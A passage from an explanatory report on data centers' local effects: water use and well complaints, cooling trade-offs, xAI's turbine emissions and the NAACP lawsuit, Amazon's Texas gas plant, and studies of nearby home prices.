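Nobody has independently established the cause. The timing suggests construction, since digging and blasting can loosen sediment. If groundwater does flow away from the homes, muddy water from the site would be less likely to reach them, but vibration could still loosen sediment in and around a well. Tests of the wells from before 2018 would help settle the question, but such tests are rare, partly because nobody requires them. After a congressional hearing on the case, the EPA wrote that neither it nor Georgia regulates private drinking water wells.

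### Unbilled water in Fayette County, Georgia

Fayette County, south of Atlanta, discovered in 2025 that a data center campus under construction had used more than 29 million gallons of water without paying for it. The developer, QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, then paid $147,474. The county's letter to the company became public in spring 2026, when a resident obtained it through a records request and posted it on Facebook.

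The county has given two accounts of what happened. In the letter, the utility said it hadn't known about one of QTS's water connections and that a second wasn't linked to the company's account. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reported that the utility's director, Vanessa Tigert, later said she might have sent the letter too soon, because her staff could have known about the connections. Other county officials now say that inspectors had seen the meter and wrongly believed it was sending readings electronically, according to The Citizen's *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy*. The county was replacing about 33,000 meters at the time.

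A billing mistake is a more likely explanation than theft, since the county accepts the blame and the company paid. It is less clear whether QTS kept to its agreed limits. Skibell reported that the volume far exceeded the peak in the project's planning documents, but QTS says it stayed within its estimates. The county didn't fine the company. "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners," Tigert said.

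Residents of the nearby Annelise Park subdivision had complained of low water pressure, and many people assumed the data center was the cause. Tigert thought the bill covered about four months, which would put the unbilled use at roughly 240,000 gallons a day. That is 1.4% of the 17.3 million gallons a day the county system produces, too little to lower pressure across the county, although it could conceivably lower pressure in one small pipe.

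County officials say the person who complained had a problem with a private well, and that QTS pumps no groundwater. They installed pressure monitors and have found no problem since, but the monitors went in after the complaints, so they didn't record the earlier pressure.

Most of this water went into concrete, dust control, truck washing and facilities for as many as 8,000 workers, and some was used to fill and test the cooling system. QTS says each finished building will use only as much water as four households because the cooling loop is closed. The claim is plausible for a dry-cooled building, but construction may continue for another three to five years. Residents who have to stop watering their lawns during a drought can reasonably ask why a building site can still use water to control dust.

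### Groundwater pumping in St. Joseph County, Indiana

Builders who need to dig below the water table first pump out the groundwater, which is called dewatering. ABC57's *The Silicon Prairie* reported that Amazon has done this at its campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, and piped the water to a ditch. Dewatering can remove far more water than a data center needs for cooling. 95.3 MNC's *Residents voice concerns over Amazon dewatering request* (2026) reported that Amazon asked in March 2026 to pump up to 35 million gallons a day for another year. That is about nine times what the city of The Dalles uses.

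Some household wells near New Carlisle began to fail in late 2024 and early 2025. WVPE's *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025) reported that farmers' ponds were drying up too. It also reported that Amazon had been pumping groundwater out of its construction site for months but hadn't yet used any for cooling. General Motors was building a battery plant in the same area. The state's Department of Natural Resources investigated three failed wells about a mile east of the town.

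The department has blamed drought and other causes, and points out that the failed wells were shallow. A spokeswoman said studies had found that the large withdrawals were not responsible, but the department didn't give the studies to the television station that asked for them, according to ABC57's *Silicon Prairie*. The department also said groundwater levels were consistent with historic ones, which is hard to reconcile with a drought bad enough to dry up wells.

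Alan Hamlet, a hydrologist at the University of Notre Dame, told the station that the drought was too mild to explain severe effects by itself and blamed drought and pumping together. One couple's well had worked for decades, including during the more serious droughts of 1988 and 2012.

Hamlet's explanation is more convincing on the public evidence. Dewatering is meant to lower the water table, and it affects shallow wells first. But how far the effect spreads depends on the soil and the rate of pumping. Water levels measured between the site and the failed wells would be much better evidence than the timing. If the state has these measurements, publishing them could resolve the dispute.

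Indiana law may give the well owners a remedy. According to the Indiana Department of Natural Resources' *Water Rights Emergency Regulation*, an owner whose small well stops giving its normal supply can file a complaint if a nearby operation can pump at least 100,000 gallons a day, and the state must investigate. If the state confirms that the operation caused the problem, the owner may be entitled to another water supply. ABC57's *Where's the Water?* reported that neighbors were still having trouble with their wells on November 18, 2026.

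The campus could also affect groundwater after construction ends. The Kankakee Aquifer supplies New Carlisle, the surrounding farms and now Amazon, according to ABC57's *Rising water demands amid influx of data centers*. Pumping for cooling would continue as long as the site operates, though probably at a much lower rate than the dewatering.

### Cloudy water in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin

The newest of the four complaints has the least evidence. Heatmap reported an allegation that construction of a data center for Vantage and Oracle in Ozaukee County, north of Milwaukee, was turning local water cloudy. No public test appears to have established the cause.

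Residents of Port Washington, where the campus is going up, were already worried about their wells. In August the city's public works board delayed deciding whether to let Vantage use old household wells during construction, after opponents said the company had promised to use only city water. Ziehm's *Data center well permit vote delayed amid uproar* reported that two of the wells would supply construction offices with at most 12,000 gallons a day, about as much as 30 four-person households use. The state expects the wells to run for 18 to 24 months before the company seals them, according to Ozaukee Press' *Vantage gets DNR permit to use private wells*.

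The project's first developer spoke of the finished campus using a million gallons of water a day, while Vantage now says 22,000, according to Ozaukee Press' *Public has key role in scrutinizing data centers*. The City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Data Center Campus* gives 22,000 gallons as the figure for a peak day.

Vantage expects the campus to need 1.3 gigawatts. At that load, 22,000 gallons a day is less than 0.003 litres per kilowatt-hour, about a tenth of the figure Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give for a typical air-cooled data center. To stay at 22,000 gallons, the campus would have to use almost no water for cooling, even in a heat wave. Once the site is running, the city can check the promise by reading the water meter on a hot day.

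### Saving water takes electricity and fans

A developer can avoid most water use by choosing dry cooling, but the site will need more electricity. Evaporative cooling at the new Louisiana campuses should cut power demand by 25% to 35% during summer peaks. A site that draws 100 MW at those peaks with evaporative cooling would therefore draw 133 to 154 MW without it.

The difference is smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center uses 6% to 10% more electricity for the same computing than another that relies heavily on evaporation. Google makes a similar argument for using water in The Dalles, where it says cooling adds only 6% to its second campus's energy use.

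Dry cooling shifts some water use to power plants but usually still reduces the total. The table gives modeled estimates from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the whole facility.

| Cooling system | On site | Including a gas power plant | Including a coal power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 0.03 | 1.20 | 2.23 |
| Liquid-cooled chips, dry coolers with some evaporation | 0.14 | 1.31 | 2.34 |
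| Liquid-cooled chips, evaporative heat removal | 1.75 | 2.92 | 3.95 |
| Water-cooled chillers | 1.90 | 3.07 | 4.10 |

If the air-cooled site needed 54% more electricity all year, the worst case above, then with gas power it would consume 1.85 litres of water for every 3.07 at the water-cooled site. Almost none of the air-cooled site's water would come from the town's drinking supply.

Dry cooling saves water but raises electricity demand on hot afternoons, which adds to the capacity shortage in regions such as PJM's. It also often requires more fans to move more air, and neighbors may hear them. A town that bans evaporative cooling to protect its water may therefore get more noise, unless it also strictly limits sound.

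Liquid-cooled AI chips ease this conflict somewhat because they can run with warmer coolant, so outside air alone can cool them for more of the year. Many designs still add evaporative cooling on the hottest days. Han and colleagues describe a new campus that has a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system" but has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day, partly for evaporative cooling in extreme heat. They suggest that water and power utilities plan together, so that a data center evaporates water when the grid is short of power and uses more electricity when the water system is under strain. This would be hardest during a heat wave that strains both systems.

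### What companies have to disclose

Large technology companies publish yearly water totals, and some break them down by site. Google reported withdrawing 7.66 billion gallons in one year, of which 5.98 billion was drinking water. Companies rarely publish their peak daily use, the figure utilities most need, or count the water used at the power plants that supply them. Only seven colocation companies have usable figures, and they account for less than a quarter of the colocation industry.

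The law requires little more. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use. Wisconsin requires meters on Vantage's construction wells but receives the readings only once a year, though the city can ask for them monthly. The planned federal survey of data centers would also cover cooling.

Much of what the public knows therefore comes from local records. Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* reports that The Dalles fought for more than a year to withhold Google's water use from a newspaper, and that Google paid the city's legal fees. Companies may have good reason to hide the details of a cooling system from competitors, but a utility can publish a customer's total and peak water use without revealing them.

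Some companies also promise to replace the water they consume. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta has pledged to restore more water than it uses by 2030 in the watersheds where it operates. Restoring a wetland upstream may help a river, but it doesn't increase the capacity of a town's treatment plant. Han and colleagues propose that companies also aim to be "pipe neutral", leaving the host town with as much spare capacity as it had before.

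### The case that the problem is overstated

Some critics think the public worries far too much about how much water data centers use. Andy Masley, a writer who made this case in 2025, says they use little compared with farms and golf courses. He also argues that coverage of the Newton County wells did not clearly distinguish the effects of construction from those of cooling. Industry representatives add that newer designs use much less water.

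The critics are right about the national total and Newton County. Builders of a warehouse or factory would also need concrete, dust control and perhaps dewatering. A town worried about wells should regulate those activities on every large site, and could require developers to test nearby wells before work begins.

However, the national comparison is a poor guide to the water supply in a particular town. The Dalles can't use water from farms in another state, and a golf course's yearly total doesn't show whether a treatment plant can handle a data center's peak. Heatmap has described the harm to water systems as both overstated and understated, depending on the place and the facility.

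### What the Florida plans would use

The 100,000 gallons of water a day promised for Project Tango, a 600 MW campus, is about 0.026 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the estimate for air-cooled chillers. That much water would supply about 250 four-person households, roughly a tenth of the homes in neighboring Arden. At 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, the campus would use 1.4 million gallons a day, and at 1.8 litres it would use 6.8 million.

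Palm Beach County's commissioners have discussed water limits, which could hold a developer to such a promise if they applied to peak daily use.

In Lakeland, a data center with 50 MW of computers would need between 114,000 and 570,000 gallons of water on an average day at the same two rates. With a peaking factor of 6, even the lower figure would rise to nearly 700,000 gallons on the hottest day. Lakeland would therefore need to know the cooling design before it could judge whether its water system had enough capacity.

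## Do data centers pollute the air and set back climate goals?

Data centers add to greenhouse gas emissions, mostly at the power plants that supply them. Supplying a steady 100 MW from efficient gas plants emits about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Most data centers emit little on site because their diesel generators seldom run. The main exceptions are those with their own gas turbines, such as xAI's in the Memphis area. Nobody has monitored the air there well enough to show how much of the exhaust neighbors breathe.

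### What a 100 MW load emits

According to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, an efficient gas plant emits 111.26 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of electricity, or about 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour. A 100 MW load uses 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, so powering it with gas at that rate would emit 351,000 tonnes. Coal plants would emit 818,000 tonnes to produce the same electricity.

The right figure for a particular data center depends on which power plants run because of it. Suppose a grid gets half its power from gas and half from nuclear, wind and solar plants that already produce all they can. The extra electricity for the data center then comes from gas, so its "marginal" emissions, those that would not have happened without it, are the full 351,000 tonnes. Using the grid's average emissions of 200 kilograms per megawatt-hour would put the data center's share at 175,000 tonnes.

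Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recommend marginal figures for judging new demand. These change hourly and can be close to zero when a region has more wind power than it can use. Over several years, they also depend on which plants utilities build or keep open to meet that demand.

Leaks add to the warming caused by burning natural gas, because the gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume that 2.3% of the gas leaks. That would increase the warming effect by roughly a quarter over 100 years and about 70% over 20 years. In their table, the increase is less than 1%, apparently because they entered the leakage rate as 0.023 in a formula that takes a percentage. Coal is still worse for the climate than gas after this correction.

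### How many turbines xAI has run

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX. It powers its Colossus data centers with gas turbines on both sides of the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, and it ran many of them without air permits. The counts below come from Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

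| Place and time | Turbines | Air permit |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, by mid-2025 | 35 | None at first; the county permitted 15 in July 2025 |
| Southaven, end of 2025 | 27, able to generate at least 495 MW | None; the state considered them exempt |
| Southaven, March 2026 | 41 permanent turbines approved, 1,200 MW | State permit, which the NAACP has appealed |
| Southaven, June 2026 | 57 temporary turbines | None; exemption in dispute |

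xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that the Memphis turbines needed no permits because temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days, according to a news report quoted by Willison, in *How come I can’t breathe?*. Mississippi's environmental regulator took a similar view of the turbines in Southaven, which sit on trailers. It placed them in a "temporary-mobile" category that may operate for less than a year, Mississippi Free Press reported.

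### What air monitoring found in Memphis

xAI opened its first Colossus data center in southwest Memphis on September 1, 2024. The area already had a refinery, factories and some of the city's dirtiest air, but the neighborhoods closest to the data center had no permanent air monitor.

University of Memphis researchers therefore used a computer model, described by Batbaatar and colleagues in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, to calculate how the emissions xAI had reported to the county would spread to two neighborhoods, 2.5 and 6.8 miles away. In the model, fine particles rose by about 1%, from a level already above the national limit. Sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide stayed well below their limits. Satellite data from before and after the opening showed no significant change in fine particles.

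The model relied on the company's figures and assumed that the turbines ran normally, so its results needed to be checked against measurements. The researchers' only direct check was a test that the city commissioned for June 13 and 16, 2025. Its results agreed closely with the model for several pollutants, but it was not sensitive enough to detect traces of others, such as benzene. MLK50 (2025) reported that the city called the test results "only a snapshot in time" but also "definitive and reassuring", a description that two days of testing cannot support.

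In a different satellite analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers examined nitrogen dioxide, a gas that turbines produce. Its average concentration in South Memphis was 3% higher after June 2024 than before. Peak concentrations right around the data center rose by 79%.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the University of Memphis study. A plume that changes direction with the wind can cause sharp peaks in one place while barely changing the average across a neighborhood. But satellites measure pollution through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just at head height. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out changes in weather, traffic or other factories as the cause.

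Residents then set up their own monitors. From November 2025 to March 2026, the monitors recorded average fine particle levels above the EPA's annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic meter at all three sites, and above 15 at one (Stephenson, 2026, *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*). The Shelby County Health Department objected that the low-cost PurpleAir monitors do not meet federal requirements. The researchers defended their report as "valuable evidence" of chronic exposure (Stephenson, 2026, *Shelby Co. Health Department Questions Integrity of Community Air Monitoring Report Data*).

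The researchers had tested their monitors beside official ones for a month, so the readings deserve more weight than the department gave them. Still, four months of data are not an annual average, and the monitors can't show where the particles came from. If the University of Memphis model is right, the turbines there added about 0.1 micrograms, a very small part of the gap between 9 and 15. The community group plans to study wind direction, which could help identify the sources. The health department planned to reopen an official monitoring site in June, after South Memphis had gone more than a decade without one.

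In October, State Representative Justin Pearson disputed the health department's claims about xAI's pollution and endorsed a moratorium ahead of a possible city council vote, according to The Daily Memphian's *Justin J. Pearson disputes Health Department claims surrounding SpaceXAI’s air pollution*.

### The lawsuit over Southaven

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that the 27 turbines in Southaven could emit more than 1,700 US tons (about 1,540 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides a year. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and fine particles. A new plant that could emit 250 US tons a year generally needs a permit before construction and must use the best available pollution controls.

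The NAACP's lawyers also estimate emissions of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school about a mile, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. By the fall, as the number of turbines grew, the alleged totals had reached more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

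All of these are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements. Tri-State Defender reported that, because of the state's exemption, nobody was officially tracking the turbines' emissions. Brent Mayo, an xAI vice president, told regulators that all the company's turbines have "advanced emission controls". Measurements from the exhaust stacks would show how well those controls work, but xAI doesn't appear to have published any.

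In January 2026 the EPA ruled that turbines like these need permits. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal camera on a drone recorded unpermitted turbines still running (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). The images can't show how much pollution the turbines released.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, so the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue polluters is unconstitutional, according to Our Tupelo. The Justice Department tried to intervene on xAI's side in June, and wrote that the suit threatened national security because the company's AI supports military operations, Mississippi Free Press reported.

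On October 19 the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 it denied xAI's motion to dismiss, according to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". Federal rules treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. Brown accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits, but held that this did not bind the court.

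That ruling settles an important legal question in the NAACP's favor, but the case continues. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It doesn't have to prove that anyone became ill, so a win would not establish that the turbines harmed people's health.

### What the permit for 41 turbines changes

In March, Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 permanent gas turbines. Jaricus Whitlock, an air permit manager for the state, said modeling showed their emissions would stay within federal and state standards (Stribling, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*).

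xAI estimated in its application that these turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of other air pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If the turbines generated 1,200 MW all year, the estimate would equal about 520 kilograms of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, about 30% more than the efficient gas plant described earlier.

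The permanent turbines seem likely to pollute local air less than the temporary ones. They would emit about 1.1 tons of air pollutants per megawatt of capacity, whereas the NAACP's estimate for the first 27 turbines is 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides alone. The estimates come from opposing sides, but they suggest that requiring a permit can greatly reduce pollution from on-site generation.

The NAACP has also appealed the permit. It argues that the Memphis area fails federal smog standards, so the state's rules required xAI to offset its emissions by paying for cuts at other nearby polluters.

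### Putting a price on the health effects

In February, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit, announced a study of the 41 turbines then awaiting approval. Particle pollution from the turbines could cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, according to the NAACP.

Researchers usually produce such figures by estimating the plant's emissions, modeling how much they raise pollution in each neighborhood, using earlier studies to estimate the resulting illnesses and deaths, and assigning a dollar value to each case. Deaths usually make up most of the total. Federal agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so $30 million to $44 million could represent about three or four deaths a year.

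Each step adds uncertainty. Actual emissions may be well below the permitted amount, and researchers have to assume that a very small increase in particles carries a proportionally small risk. Nobody could confirm three extra deaths from death records in a metropolitan area of more than a million people. The estimate is not a count of identified deaths, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding whether better pollution controls are worth their cost.

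The health study and the state's modeling could both be correct. Regulators checked whether pollution would stay below legal limits, while the health study added up small risks across a large population. Fine particles can harm people even at concentrations below those limits.

### Diesel backup generators

Diesel generators are dirty for the amount of electricity they produce. Based on Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures for equipment without pollution controls, a diesel generator emits about 15 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, roughly 45 times as much as gas power.

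But backup generators run very little, which limits their total emissions. Suppose a 100 MW data center ran all its generators at full load for 20 hours a year, for tests and a short outage. They would emit about 30 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas plants supplying the site for the rest of the year would emit about 290 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Backup generators therefore matter very little for the climate. They could matter more for local air, because their exhaust comes out near the ground and sometimes close to homes.

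The 30-tonne figure is probably too high for a modern site, since federal limits for new emergency generators of this size are less than half the uncontrolled rate. But one company has proposed installing 891 generators at a single data center complex south of Dallas, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*. If neighboring data centers all lost power, thousands of engines could run at once for hours.

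*The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, estimates the health cost of Virginia's data center generators at $220 million to $300 million a year, assuming they emit 10% of what their permits allow. If they emitted 5%, the cost would be half as large. The paper's national estimate, which also includes power plants and chip factories, exceeds $20 billion a year by around 2030 and depends on forecasts of data center growth.

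No one appears to have published air measurements taken at homes around a large data center before and after it installed backup generators. A town could start with operating logs, using the hours each generator ran to estimate actual emissions instead of relying on the permitted maximum. It would also need to know whether operators had begun running their generators to help the grid during heat waves, since even 100 extra hours a year would multiply the emissions in the example by six.

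### The Pecos County plant

On August 7, Amazon confirmed that it was backing GW Ranch, the off-grid gas plant in Pecos County, Texas (BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026)). The plant has a state permit to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If it emitted that much, it would be the country's largest single source of greenhouse gases, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, written for the energy data company Cleanview. The permit also allows more than 12,000 tons of other pollutants, Oil and Gas Watch reported.

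A permit limit is the most a plant may emit. Regulators typically calculate it as if every machine ran at full power all year, and Thomas points out that companies rarely emit that much. The 35 turbines at GW Ranch can generate up to 7.65 gigawatts combined, but the permit describes a normal output of 5 gigawatts. The remaining turbines could cover for others during repairs. If the 33 million tons is based on all 35 running constantly, a steady 5 gigawatts would produce about 22 million tons, which is still what 2.4 gigawatts of coal plants would emit running nonstop.

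Actual emissions will start much lower. The first gigawatt should begin operating in 2027, and the plant is due to approach 5 gigawatts by 2031, according to *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a campaign page from Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon. In July, workers were still clearing the land.

Amazon says the plant won't raise electricity costs for Texas families and that the campus can move to grid power once a connection is available. The project's original developer has also planned up to 750 MW of solar panels there. These would produce perhaps 200 MW on average, or about 4% of the plant's normal output.

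### More gas, and coal plants that stay open

The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 74 large gas plants planned to supply US data centers directly, 32 of them in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Texas plants could emit more than 287 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about 4% of current US emissions.

Companies will probably build far less than this. Inside Climate News quotes an expert who expects that some of the Texas projects will never happen and others will grow slowly, about 100 MW at a time. But some construction has begun. The 12 largest gas projects planned in the state are all for data centers.

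Developers are buying simpler gas turbines and piston engines because manufacturers have long waiting lists for the most efficient gas plants, which use a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and drive a second turbine. The simpler machines burn more gas for the same electricity, and they make up nearly half the gas generation proposed for data centers nationwide.

Data centers also give utilities a reason to keep old coal plants running. In July 2025, Georgia's regulators approved a plan to run several coal units for longer than Georgia Power had intended. The utility was forecasting rapid growth in demand, most of it from data centers. The Energy Department has also used emergency orders to keep open some coal plants that their owners wanted to close. No published estimate appears to separate the effect of data centers from that of federal policy nationwide.

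### Climate goals in the August debates

Climate goals played a small part in the August moratoriums. Lakeland, Palm Beach County and Savannah did not cite climate goals as a reason, although Savannah did cite diesel exhaust and waste heat. Councils may have avoided the subject because their land-use powers are local, while carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released.

The companies' own climate targets are under more obvious strain. Google reported that its emissions were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019, and Microsoft reported a 29% increase from 2020 to 2023. Both blamed data centers for much of the growth, and both have targets for 2030. Amazon's emissions are also rising, but it says it still intends to reach net zero by 2040. A gas plant that reaches full size in 2031 would normally have decades of use left in 2040, so to meet that target Amazon would have to close it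 early, capture its carbon or pay for very large reductions elsewhere.

### Clean power purchases and relocated projects

Technology companies are among the largest buyers of clean power. Amazon says it has enabled 10 gigawatts of carbon-free energy in Texas, across 40 projects. If those are mostly wind and solar farms that average 30% of their maximum output, they generate about 26 million megawatt-hours a year. The Pecos County campus would use about 44 million a year at a steady 5 gigawatts. Amazon counts the clean power toward the data centers it already operates.

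These purchases reduce emissions only if they lead to wind or solar farms that nobody would have built otherwise. Timing also matters, because a company can buy as much solar power in a year as its data centers use while their extra demand keeps gas plants running every night. Its annual report may still show the electricity as clean.

Industry supporters also argue that blocking a data center may only move its emissions. If a 100 MW project moved from a place where gas plants would have powered it to one where coal plants would, its emissions would rise by about 467,000 tonnes a year. They would fall if it moved to a place with spare wind or hydroelectric power. The Texas pause could push projects toward more gas, since Governor Abbott wants developers to build their own power plants instead of taking electricity from the grid.

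Local moratoriums are therefore a weak tool for cutting carbon dioxide, especially since SemiAnalysis found that most of them delay little construction. They can do more for local air. If a town keeps out a data center with its own turbines, the town's residents avoid the exhaust, though people elsewhere may have to breathe it if the data center is built near them instead.

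## What happens to land, home values and town budgets near data centers?

Large data centers may lower the price of nearby homes by a few percent, even where countywide prices hold steady or rise. They can warm the air slightly for about a third of a mile downwind, but a widely reported claim that their waste heat warms the land for miles around has little support. Some counties collect a lot of tax from them, but a typical county gains only 100 to 200 permanent jobs.

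### How much land a campus takes

Sabey Data Centers got approval for a 250 MW campus on 130 acres near Indianapolis, according to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*. That is about 2 MW per acre. Developers hope to build the much larger Stratos Project on 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah, an area nearly three times the size of Manhattan.

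A 130-acre data center campus takes up about as much land as a large warehouse park. The same land could hold about 390 houses at three per acre, or 2.3 million square feet of warehouses at the building density planned for Project Tango.

Buffers and power supply can add much more land. A square 100-acre site needs almost 220 acres in total if it has 500 feet of empty land on every side. A power line in a 150-foot-wide corridor needs 18 acres per mile, though farmers can often keep using the ground beneath it. If solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying a steady 100 MW would take 400 MW of panels, which typically cover at least 2,000 acres. That land may be far from the data center.

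Nobody appears to have published a national count of farmland lost to data centers. If each of the roughly 3,000 data centers operating in the United States had taken 130 acres of farmland, the total would be 390,000 acres, or about 0.04% of the country's farmland. The true figure is probably much lower, because most data centers are smaller and many stand on industrial land. But a single project could take a noticeable share of a rural county's flat, well-connected fields.

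Even less is known about how data centers affect habitat. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite evidence that noise from human activity can change animals' behavior and reproduction, but that evidence does not come from data centers.

### Why data centers end up beside homes

Northern Virginia attracted data centers because it had open land, a growing power system and a dense fiber-optic network from the dot-com boom, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*. The National Association of Realtors' *2026 Data Center Impact Report* maps 213 data centers in Loudoun County and 63 in Prince William County, together about 19% of the 1,474 it identified nationwide.

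Home builders want much of the same land, since houses also need good roads and utilities. The region is short of more than 75,000 homes, but local zoning can make a data center quicker to build than housing. Data center developers can also pay more. GlobeSt's *Data Centers Muscle In on Developers' Turf* (2026) reported that one paid $31 million for a Prince William tract with rights for 250 homes. At that price, a home builder would have spent $124,000 on land for each house. A data center built on a site planned for housing is also likely to have houses next to it.

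In June 2025, the city council of Chesapeake, in southeastern Virginia, voted unanimously against a proposed data center, although the developer had promised tax revenue "in the millions of dollars". The site was a couple of hundred feet from one resident's house, across a small pond, according to *Virginia is for … data centers?* (Murphy and Feng, 2025).

Developers are increasingly building outside dense suburbs. The typical large data center opening in 2026 has 32 housing units per square mile around it, compared with 116 in 2017, according to figures in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*. Only eight opened in 2017, so that year's figure is less reliable. People near the newer sites tend to have lower incomes and less access to lawyers, which may make it harder for them to negotiate with a developer.

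### How researchers study home prices

Counties with more data centers generally have higher home values, but this comparison is misleading because developers often choose prosperous places that were already growing.

One better method uses thousands of sales to estimate how much features such as a home's size, age and distance from a train station affect its price. Researchers can then compare the prices of homes that are alike in those ways but at different distances from a data center.

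Terry Clower and Keith Waters of George Mason University did this for 2023 sales in Northern Virginia. Homes closer to data centers tended to sell for more, according to George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). This was true of detached houses, townhouses and condos. Clower and Waters considered 13 factors, including distance from industrial land, and had expected homes farther from data centers to be worth more, according to FXBG Advance's *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*.

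The result doesn't mean data centers make homes more valuable. Waters attributes it partly to the roads, jobs and utilities that attract both buyers and data centers, and partly to data centers that most people never notice. Many of the data centers are beside highways or under Dulles airport's flight path, where prices were already lower. Because the study covers a single year, it can't show whether a home's price changed when a data center opened. Waters also suspects that the housing shortage makes buyers less selective, so data centers could affect prices more where buyers have more choice.

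Another method compares how prices change near a data center and in similar places farther away after it opens. If prices rise 10% nearby and 12% farther away, researchers attribute the 2-point gap to the data center. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu 2026), a Princeton thesis, used this method in Virginia and Texas, comparing properties within 1.5 miles of a data center with others 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect was close to zero, but prices fell by 1.3% to 1.8% near mid-size and large facilities, or $6,500 to $9,000 on a $500,000 home. Rents near these facilities also fell.

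A nationwide study found a larger drop in home values, 6.8%, near hyperscale data centers, and the effect faded beyond about 14 kilometers (9 miles), according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). Large facilities of other kinds had little effect.

Studies of whole counties or labor markets, by contrast, find that home prices rise. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* estimates an increase of 2% to 5% in places that get a large data center. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds sustained increases.

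| Study | Area compared | Effect on home prices |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Northern Virginia homes at different distances | No sign of a loss near data centers |
| Liu | Within 1.5 miles, against 5–10 miles away | About zero overall; down 1.3–1.8% near mid-size and large sites |
| Hyperscale study, in The Close | Homes near new hyperscale sites nationwide | Down 6.8% |
| Brookings | Local labor markets with data centers, against those where projects were canceled | Up 2–5% |
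| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties | Up |

These findings can all be true, because new jobs and tax revenue may increase demand for homes throughout a county while noise and an industrial view reduce it close to the site.

### Why an average can hide losses

Suppose 1,000 homes sell within 1.5 miles of a data center, and 30 of them are close enough that residents can hear it at night. If those 30 sell for 10% less and the other sales are unaffected, the average price falls by only 0.3%. Few studies could distinguish that from chance, but the seller of a $500,000 home among those 30 would lose $50,000.

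An Indiana study that Sabey commissioned has a similar problem. Integra Realty Resources, a consulting firm, found that homes within 1.5 miles of four large data centers gained 42% in value from 2021 to 2026, compared with 41% in the surrounding markets. But Bisnow's breakdown shows that the favorable average comes from one county. Prices rose 49% near Amazon's New Carlisle campus, compared with 32% across St. Joseph County. Homes near the other three sites gained 1, 6 and 9 percentage points less than their county averages.

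The data may also miss the nearest homes. Researchers often take prices from the listing service that real estate agents use, which excludes private sales. The Center for Regional Analysis' *Impact of Electric Substations on Home Sales Prices* (2025) notes this exclusion in its own data. If a data center company buys the closest houses directly from their owners, those sales may never appear.

The residents suing over noise in Dowagiac and Mount Pleasant allege that their homes have lost value, but no court appears to have ruled on those claims. There also appears to be no published study of sale prices for homes where noise was measured. Such a study would be hard to do because only a few homes near any one site sell each year.

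### Do data centers warm their surroundings?

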